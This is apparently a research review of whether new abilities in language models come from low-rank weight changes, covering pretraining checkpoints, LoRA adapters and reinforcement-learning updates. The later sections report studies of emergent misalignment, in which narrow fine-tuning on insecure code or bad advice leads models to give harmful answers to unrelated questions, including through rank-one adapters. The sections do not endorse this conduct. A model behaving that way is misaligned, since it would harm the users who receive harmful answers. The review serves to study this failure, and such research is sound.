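In one experiment, Baherwani and colleagues limited the rank by training a network with 128 heads whose query vectors had only one entry, so each query-key product had rank one at most. The network still learned the parity task quickly, which shows that low-rank attention weights can be enough when there are many heads. The same design learned the cellular automata much more slowly, but the query-key product may not be the reason, because the value vectors also had only one entry.

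The rank needed for an attention pattern also depends on how the model represents position. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) compares heads that attend to the preceding token in several models. If a model has a learned vector for each position, such a head can match every position's vector with the one before it, which could take hundreds of outer products. In Pythia, which uses rotary encoding, the head can give every token the same query and the same key and let the rotation favour a distance of one, so its query-key product has rank one.

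### Update windows in two language models

Xu's update windows are the main evidence that language models change along a few directions at a time. In four runs of a 51-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the largest gap was between the second and third singular values. The ratio of the second to the third rose from about 1.2 to an average peak of 1.75, then levelled off and fell back below 1.2. Xu's count of three leading directions for GPT-2 is based on a much weaker gap.

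Neither experiment shows when a model acquired an ability. The GPT-2 measurements start at step 13,800, late in pretraining, and continue through a switch to a different collection of text at step 17,800. The gap ratio dropped soon after the switch, so it responds to a change in the training data. In the smaller model, the ratio collapsed at about step 7,500 (± 300) in every run. The onset of an ability would probably vary more between seeds, as it did in the Pythia models, so the collapse may instead reflect something all the runs shared, such as the learning-rate schedule.

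The count of two is also uncertain. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, another paper by Xu, analyses a 51-million-parameter model that also learned a retrieval task. The largest gap came after the first singular value in 56 of 72 windows. Xu also concludes that all ten singular values in each window were signal, whereas the other paper treats most as noise. Both papers count directions in parameter space, not the rank of a change in an attention matrix.

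### Query and key spectra settle early

In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 87 million parameters, some with only attention layers and others with the usual MLPs, and measured the stable rank of the weight matrices themselves. The stable rank of the query and key matrices changed little after the first quarter of training. In the attention-only models, the stable rank of the output matrix kept rising for much longer.

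The query and key matrices settled with spectra two to three times flatter under Muon, which spreads each update over many directions, than under AdamW. Yet after 30 billion tokens, the losses from the two optimisers differed by no more than about 0.002 nats. The stable rank of a trained query matrix therefore partly reflects the optimiser, and large differences in it can have little effect on overall performance.

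The timing is imprecise because the saved checkpoints were a quarter of the training run apart. In the longest runs, the first checkpoint came after about 26 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so the spectra could have settled before, during or after they formed.

In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked the spectra more closely in GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 2 billion parameters. They divided each matrix's singular values by their sum to compare only the shape of the spectra. In the smallest GPT-2 model, this shape had nearly settled by step 1,000, when the rapid early fall in loss ended, although the weights were still far from their final values.

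Part of that contrast comes from Zhang and colleagues' use of cosine similarity, which is high for almost any two sorted lists of positive numbers. For example, a list of equal singular values has a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the singular values of a large random square matrix. But they also found that the change in the spectrum's shape from one measurement to the next fell from about 0.01 to 0.0001, which supports the claim that the shape settled early.

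*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined seven Pythia models and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000. Function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, appeared at around step 16,000. If Pythia's singular values settle as early as GPT-2's, the function-vector heads must form afterward, without much change in those values.

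A rank-one update to a weight matrix can leave all its singular values unchanged. For example, training could replace one of the matrix's input directions with a previously unused, perpendicular one and keep the same output direction and strength. A study that tracks only singular values would miss this change. *Diffract* (2026) also compares the singular directions at different points in training, which would reveal it.

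### The closest measurements so far

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) computed the effective rank and stable rank of the weight change between consecutive checkpoints, which is the relevant quantity here. They did this for attention and MLP matrices in models with 60, 130 and 350 million parameters. They aimed to compare ordinary pretraining with methods that save memory by restricting the rank of weights or updates, so they did not relate these ranks to the onset of an ability.

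Li followed individual heads across an onset, measuring the eigenvalues of each head's query-key product rather than rank. The study used 22 public checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. If a head gives every pair of tokens the same score in either order, its product is symmetric and all its eigenvalues are real. Large imaginary parts mean that the order matters.

All heads started with eigenvalues that had the large imaginary parts expected of random matrices. Most later lost much of this structure, but the strongest previous-token heads kept it. This difference appeared when the heads began to attend to previous tokens, and most of the decline in the other heads came later. Li concludes that the spectral profile reflects the head's function rather than preceding it.

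In small two-layer models, Li also added penalties that discouraged these structures during training. Every group of models still learned induction, but later. Penalising asymmetry in models with learned position vectors made them take 2.9 times as long. The usual structure therefore makes the ability easier to learn but is not necessary for it. No one has tested whether the same is true of a low-rank weight change.

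### How checkpoint spacing blurs an onset

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for induction heads and attention sinks in three models with about a billion active parameters. The sampled checkpoints were far apart, so the timing can be determined only roughly.

| Model | Event | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Strongest final induction head forms | Between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens |
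| OLMo 1B | Attention sinks rise from 7% to 70% of heads | Between 117 and 264 billion tokens |
| OLMoE | Induction heads form | By 20 billion tokens, at the earliest checkpoint |

Xu describes the rise in OLMo as a sharp transition. But the two checkpoints are 70,000 training steps apart, so a gradual rise over tens of thousands of steps would look the same.

Xu dates the formation of Pythia's induction heads to about 6 billion tokens, counting a head as an induction head if it attends to the correct token at least 50 times as much as to other tokens. But in a separate check in the same paper, one head already had a ratio of 125 at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The choice of checkpoints alone had made the onset appear about three times later than it was.

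The heads that perform induction also change during training. Xu compared the heads that first passed the threshold with those that passed it at the end of training, and found that only about a third of the combined set appeared in both. Some early induction heads became attention sinks and stopped contributing. Others began attending to earlier copies of the current token and still helped with induction. A study that chose heads from the final model could therefore measure weight changes in the wrong heads.

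Saving more checkpoints would help with both problems. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found Pythia's public checkpoints too widely spaced between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to follow the formation of induction heads. The study therefore trained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. At four bytes per weight, those 200 checkpoints would take up only about 11 gigabytes.

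### One skill among many

Closer checkpoints would still not isolate a single ability, because ΔW contains everything the model learned between them. Suppose ten abilities each add one outer product of equal strength to the same matrix, and all their directions are perpendicular. ΔW then has ten equal singular values, so its singular directions are not unique, and the decomposition may return mixtures of the ten abilities' directions. The leading direction might not match any ability, even though each one contributed a rank-one change.

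A stronger shared change can also hide a weaker one. If a general drift has strength 5 and a new ability adds a perpendicular direction of strength 1, that direction accounts for only 1/26 of the sum of squares, or about 4%.

Xu's retrieval experiment suggests that this happens in practice. In a tenth of the training sequences, the 51-million-parameter model had to recall a value paired with a codeword. In one run, its accuracy on this task swung between 40% and 78% over much of training, while its loss on ordinary text fell steadily. Xu compared checkpoints at the peaks and troughs. Only 4–10% of the squared length of the difference between their weights lay along the leading direction of the training path.

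By the end of that run, accuracy had fallen to 16%. When Xu reset the optimiser and raised the learning rate, accuracy rose back to 78% within 1,000 steps. The weights moved little along the leading direction during this recovery, so tracking only that direction would have missed it. The rank of the retrieval change can't be inferred from this experiment, because the weight differences also include noise and everything else the model learned in the meantime.

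The leading direction may not be very informative, because it accounted for 78–81% of the sum of squares in each layer's path, about the same as in an uncentred random walk.

Much else in a model can change around the time it acquires an ability. For the copying task, Baherwani and colleagues' figures imply that roughly a third to two-thirds of the heads in Pythia-410M, depending on the seed, met the criterion for turning into attention sinks. The patching analysis excludes those heads, but a weight change measured over the whole model would include them. Olsson and colleagues found that when induction emerged, models became better at predicting repeated sequences but worse when a familiar token had a new continuation.

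### The missing experiment

Public checkpoints are enough to test whether the weight change is low-rank when a model abruptly acquires an ability, and whether that change is responsible for the ability. Pythia-410M is a good candidate because it has ten training runs with different random seeds, which learn the same string-copying task at different times.

1. Date the onset for each seed, and choose seeds that learn the task after step 1,000, where the checkpoints are evenly spaced.
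2. Find the important heads by patching attention patterns at the onset. Select them on one set of prompts and confirm them on another.
3. For each of these heads, measure the change in the query-key product between the checkpoints on either side of the onset. The head size of 64 limits this change to rank 128. Because of the rotary encoding, repeat the measurement for several distances between tokens.
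4. Compare the result with equally long intervals before and after the onset, and with the same interval in seeds that do not gain the ability then. These seeds have the same learning rate and weight decay at that step. A head's number means nothing across seeds, so the comparison should match heads by what they do.
5. Add the full changes in these heads' query and key weights to the earlier checkpoint. If the ability appears, try again with only the few strongest singular directions, then with everything except those directions. Random directions scaled to the same total size would serve as a control.

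If the full weight change in step 5 does not produce the ability, the attention patterns must also depend on changes elsewhere in the model. The rank of the query-key change in those heads would then describe only part of what the model learned.

Testing whether the weight change determines *when* the ability appears requires new training runs. The first run would save closely spaced checkpoints to identify the leading directions of the change. A second run would restart before the onset, with the same data in the same order, and remove those directions from every update to the chosen heads. A third run would instead remove random directions that account for an equal share of each update's length. If only the second run learned the ability late or failed to learn it, the leading directions would matter for the onset.

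Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps and tested them every ten steps. The models learned to finish words that had occurred earlier, but none learned to copy a string, so finishing words would be a better task for this experiment. The experiment should also check whether other attention heads take over when the chosen ones cannot change along their usual directions, since Li's small models learned induction in other ways.

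## Are abilities and behaviours added by fine-tuning low-rank too?

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a pretrained model to a narrower purpose. A low-rank weight change is often enough to add an ability or behaviour, but many experiments showing this force the change to have low rank. When every weight is free to train, the change can have nearly full rank, even if one direction in each matrix is much stronger than the rest.

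### Low rank by design

The usual way to restrict the rank is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes each pretrained matrix W and trains only a small addition, called an adapter, so that the model computes with

W + αBA,

where α is a fixed scale, B has r columns and A has r rows. The weight change is αBA, so its rank is at most r. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-one adapter trains 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

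*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that rank-one adapters gave a 32-billion-parameter model 73–90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning. A low-rank change can therefore add much of an ability. This doesn't show that ordinary training makes low-rank changes, because the adapters were restricted to them. The rank-one limit also applies to each matrix separately, and the adapters together had roughly 10 million trainable weights, about 0.03% as many as the full model.

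The rank can end up well below the limit. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) studied a chess model in which the change made by reinforcement learning could have rank up to 32 in each matrix, but its effective rank averaged 2.5. Effective rank here is 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is each direction's share of the sum of squares, and it gives little weight to weak directions. For the earlier spectrum of one 10 and a hundred 1s, it is about 4 instead of 89. LoRA itself may also favour low rank, because it trains a product of two matrices and normally starts one of them at zero, which can make directions grow at very different speeds.

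### One strong direction after reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, examined models trained this way with every weight free to change. For each weight matrix, they kept only the strongest singular direction of ΔW, scaled it up to match the Frobenius norm of the full ΔW (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and added it to the base model. The resulting models averaged 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy.

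This figure overstates how much of the gain the direction recovers. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and the rank-one version scores 79.2%, it reaches 99% of the final accuracy but recovers only 96% of the gain.

The enlargement matters more. In a model trained with DAPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the leading direction had 19% of the length of ΔW, or under 4% of its sum of squares, so Cai and colleagues made it about five times stronger to match the full length of ΔW. When they varied the strength, performance peaked at about 70% of the full length, still more than three times the original strength. Moving far enough along this direction produces the ability, but the much smaller movement made in training may not be enough by itself. Several other strong directions also recovered a substantial part of the gain on their own, so the leading one is not solely responsible.

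Cai and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with other ways of fine-tuning. The last column gives the rank-one version's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems divided by the fully trained model's accuracy.

| Training method | Average length of ΔW | Leading direction's share of length | Rank-one accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62% |
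| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Distillation on another model's answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |

They conclude that the rank-one effect is most pronounced in reinforcement learning. But rank-one accuracy falls steadily as the update gets longer, and does not follow the leading direction's share. Supervised fine-tuning produced an update about a thousand times longer than reinforcement learning did, and the test then made its leading direction 13 times stronger, which may have broken the model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised model still had only 47% of its full accuracy when the test kept the strongest 90% of directions and enlarged them only slightly. The methods also started from different base models.

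A second claim, that the leading direction changes linearly with accuracy, has weaker support. The average fit was high (R² = 0.91), but each direction has thousands of entries and there were far fewer checkpoints. With so few checkpoints, the fitting method, partial least squares, would give an R² close to 1 even for unrelated random directions, because they would be almost perpendicular to one another.

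### Few changed weights, nearly full rank

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the rank-one result. In the public models the paper examined, reinforcement learning left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged. Yet in the four models whose ranks it reports, the weight changes averaged 99.2–99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

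We can infer little about an update's rank from the number of weights it changes. A 4,096-by-4,096 identity matrix has full rank, although only 0.02% of its entries are nonzero. If every entry were one instead, the matrix would have rank one. *GeoRA* (2026) also finds that setting most entries of a random matrix to zero hardly changes the shape of its spectrum.

The two findings about rank are also compatible, because an update can be full-rank and still have one direction that stands out. Rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small. For example, ΔW might have one singular value of 12.6 and 4,095 singular values of 1. Its rank would be 4,096, the maximum, but its largest singular value would be 19% of its Frobenius norm, as in the DAPO model, compared with about 3% in a random matrix of this size. Its stable rank would be 27, and its effective rank would be over 4,000.

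Rounding may account for some of the high rank. Most of these models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. Smaller changes disappear when the weight is stored. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the fixed tolerance Mukherjee and colleagues used can miscount unchanged weights, because the step size depends on the size of the weight. With a corrected test on a newer set of models, reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged, and most of this sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate. In a run described in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), over 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one update to the next, but only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights did. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) also attributes the sparsity to rounding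 and the small learning rates used in reinforcement learning.

Rounding can turn a low-rank change into a high-rank one. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank one. If the storage format allows only multiples of 3, the rows are rounded to (0, 3) and (3, 3), and the rank rises to two. In a large matrix, the rounding errors would spread over nearly every direction. The reported ranks of over 99% could therefore partly reflect how the weights were stored, though this is an inference. Measuring ΔW from the 32-bit weights would show whether they do.

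Zhu and colleagues also find that reinforcement learning mostly avoids the "principal" directions, which are the leading singular directions of the pretrained matrix W, not of the update ΔW. An update that avoids them can therefore have any rank.

### What the weaker directions do

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) paused reinforcement learning every ten steps to replace the accumulated change in each matrix with its leading direction. Compared with ordinary training, the models earned lower rewards on the training problems but had only slightly lower test accuracy. This is stronger evidence than extracting one direction at the end, because the models had to keep learning from the truncated weights. But the truncation again imposed the low rank, so this result doesn't show that ordinary training produces it.

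Ye and colleagues argue that the weaker directions preserve other abilities. For one model, the scores were as follows.

| Model | Following instructions | General knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.2 | 74.3 | 77.4 |
| Leading directions only, enlarged | 74.6 | 71.2 | 73.2 |

The first row doesn't fit that explanation well. The original model has none of the weaker update directions, yet it scores higher than the rank-one version on all three tests. The loss must therefore come from adding the enlarged leading directions. The weaker directions might offset that damage, or the damage might never occur in ordinary training, which moves the weights much less along the leading directions. Testing the leading directions at their original strength would distinguish between these explanations.

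Ye and colleagues also trained rank-one LoRA adapters on the same task. The cosine similarity between an adapter and the leading direction from full training was close to zero, although their output sides were somewhat aligned. So the rank-one change learned with LoRA is not simply a copy of the strongest part of the change from full training.

Updates to robot-control models can be low-rank even when training doesn't cap their rank, and the cause is known. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines models that turn random noise into a movement in a few fixed steps. A small set of "timestep modules" in these models takes only the current step number as input. After reinforcement learning, 6–30 singular directions accounted for 95% of the change in these modules' weights, measured by sum of squares, compared with 250–650 after training on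 demonstrations. Reinforcement learning used only the few timesteps that the robot uses when it acts, while training on demonstrations used the whole continuous range. When Oh and colleagues limited training on demonstrations to the same few timesteps, those updates became low-rank too. The rank was limited because the modules received few distinct inputs, as with the small arithmetic transformers.

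The low-rank changes accounted for much of the new skill. In one model, the success rate on a set of manipulation tasks was 42.2% before reinforcement learning, 89.1% with all the changes, and 87.5% with only the changes to the timestep modules. Four singular directions were enough to retain most of the performance, and removing them largely destroyed it. The changes to attention and MLP matrices remained high-rank.

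### Sudden misbehaviour with a rank-one adapter

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. Turner and co-workers reported in 2025 that a single rank-one adapter could produce it, with a sharp transition during training. Their adapter changed the output matrix of one MLP block and left the attention weights unchanged.

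The adapter's rank cannot reveal when the behaviour appears, because it is one throughout training. Turner and co-workers instead looked for a turn in the adapter's path. For one of its two vectors, v, the method takes the positions five steps before and after step t and computes the cosine of the angle between

v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t).

The cosine is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and +1 if it reverses. Random steps also give a value near 0. A rise from −1 could therefore mean that the vector has turned, or only that its steady movement has slowed and noise now dominates.

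Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model, using risky financial advice. They reproduced the misalignment and found a spike in the cosine near step 200, but report that the spike's timing did not match that of the behaviour. When they continued training on good advice and then on bad advice again, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly whether or not the model was becoming more misaligned.

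This is weaker evidence against the original result than it seems. Rao and colleagues compare the spike from the rank-one adapter with misalignment scores from a different run, which used rank-32 adapters throughout the model. They also do not make clear which matrix held the rank-one adapter.

The way researchers score misalignment can make its onset look more sudden. A language model usually judges each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and a coherent answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially with the judge and the thresholds, even for identical answers.

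Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a continuous measure of misalignment, the log-probability of prewritten misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones. In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, the gradient at the first step predicted how much this measure would later change for different questions (correlation of 0.77–0.80). The relationship was about equally steep at steps 20 and 375, which suggests that much of the predictable shift happened early. But the measure also rose when the training data presented the same code as educational, so the shift was not specific to harmful training.

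The rank limit can also change which behaviour the model learns. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, with adapters on all its linear layers. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, compared with about 0.3% for full fine-tuning. They suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow coding habit, so it strengthens a general tendency the model already has.

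The series used one random seed, and the trend did not appear in models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data better, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to both rank and amount of learning. With bad medical advice, full fine-tuning did produce broad misalignment, at about 22%. Results from a rank-one adapter therefore don't reliably predict what full fine-tuning would do on the same data.

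### Releasing an ability or building one

A small weight change can have a large effect if the model already has most of what the behaviour needs. A rank-one adapter with vectors b and a changes a matrix's output for an input x by α(a·x)b. If a·x is nearly the same for every token, the adapter adds nearly the same vector everywhere. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that LoRA often works roughly this way, pushing the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly produced the same kind of broad generalisation.

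Nadaf tested whether the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning by comparing the model's internal vectors for the same text after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences gave four leading directions for each of four subjects, and these directions overlapped strongly across subjects. Removing them from the model's internal vectors throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers.

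This is good evidence that fine-tuning can release a behaviour, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention was not specific to broad misalignment. Removing the same directions from the weight gradient had no effect (misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7%). A behaviour can therefore depend on a few directions in a model's internal vectors without depending on the corresponding directions in its weight updates.

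Training can also produce misalignment in another way. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from a similar direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%. They also tried to reproduce the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, using low-rank parts of the full fine-tuning update. The result was inconclusive because the same parts of an update from training on secure code had a similarly small effect.

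Attention heads help produce these behaviours. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Three heads were among the five most important in all three versions. In the financial version, replacing the top five heads' outputs with those from the original model lowered misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5%. As with patched attention patterns, this does not show that the heads' own weights changed, or that any such change was low-rank.

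Some of the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning also seem to come from abilities the base model already had. When Cai and colleagues gave a base model only the first 20 tokens of an answer written by the rank-one version, it performed almost as well as the fully trained model. The base model could apparently do much of the remaining work but rarely began its answers the right way.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal vectors before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on individual questions afterwards. This would be expected if fine-tuning drew on existing features, but the prediction alone doesn't show that those features cause the behaviour.

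### What carries over to pretraining

Pretraining starts from random weights, so it has to build the features that fine-tuning can reuse. The rank of a fine-tuning update is therefore weak evidence of the total weight change needed to learn an ability from scratch. The reinforcement-learning results also do not concern abilities acquired abruptly. In one of Cai and colleagues' models, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 41% after a tenth of training to 46% after four-tenths and 53% at the end.

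The comparison with fine-tuning is more useful for the last stage of pretraining before an ability appears. If the first half of an induction mechanism is already in place, a small change to a later head's query and key weights could complete it. Pretraining, like fine-tuning, might therefore produce abilities from parts built earlier.

Researchers could test this idea by taking public checkpoints from several points before string copying begins, freezing their weights, and briefly training rank-one adapters on only the query and key matrices. If the adapters produced copying in checkpoints just before the onset but not in much earlier ones, the model must have built other necessary parts in between. If they worked equally well on a model with random weights, the adapters could be building the ability themselves.

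Success would still show only that a low-rank change *could* complete the ability, not that pretraining made one.
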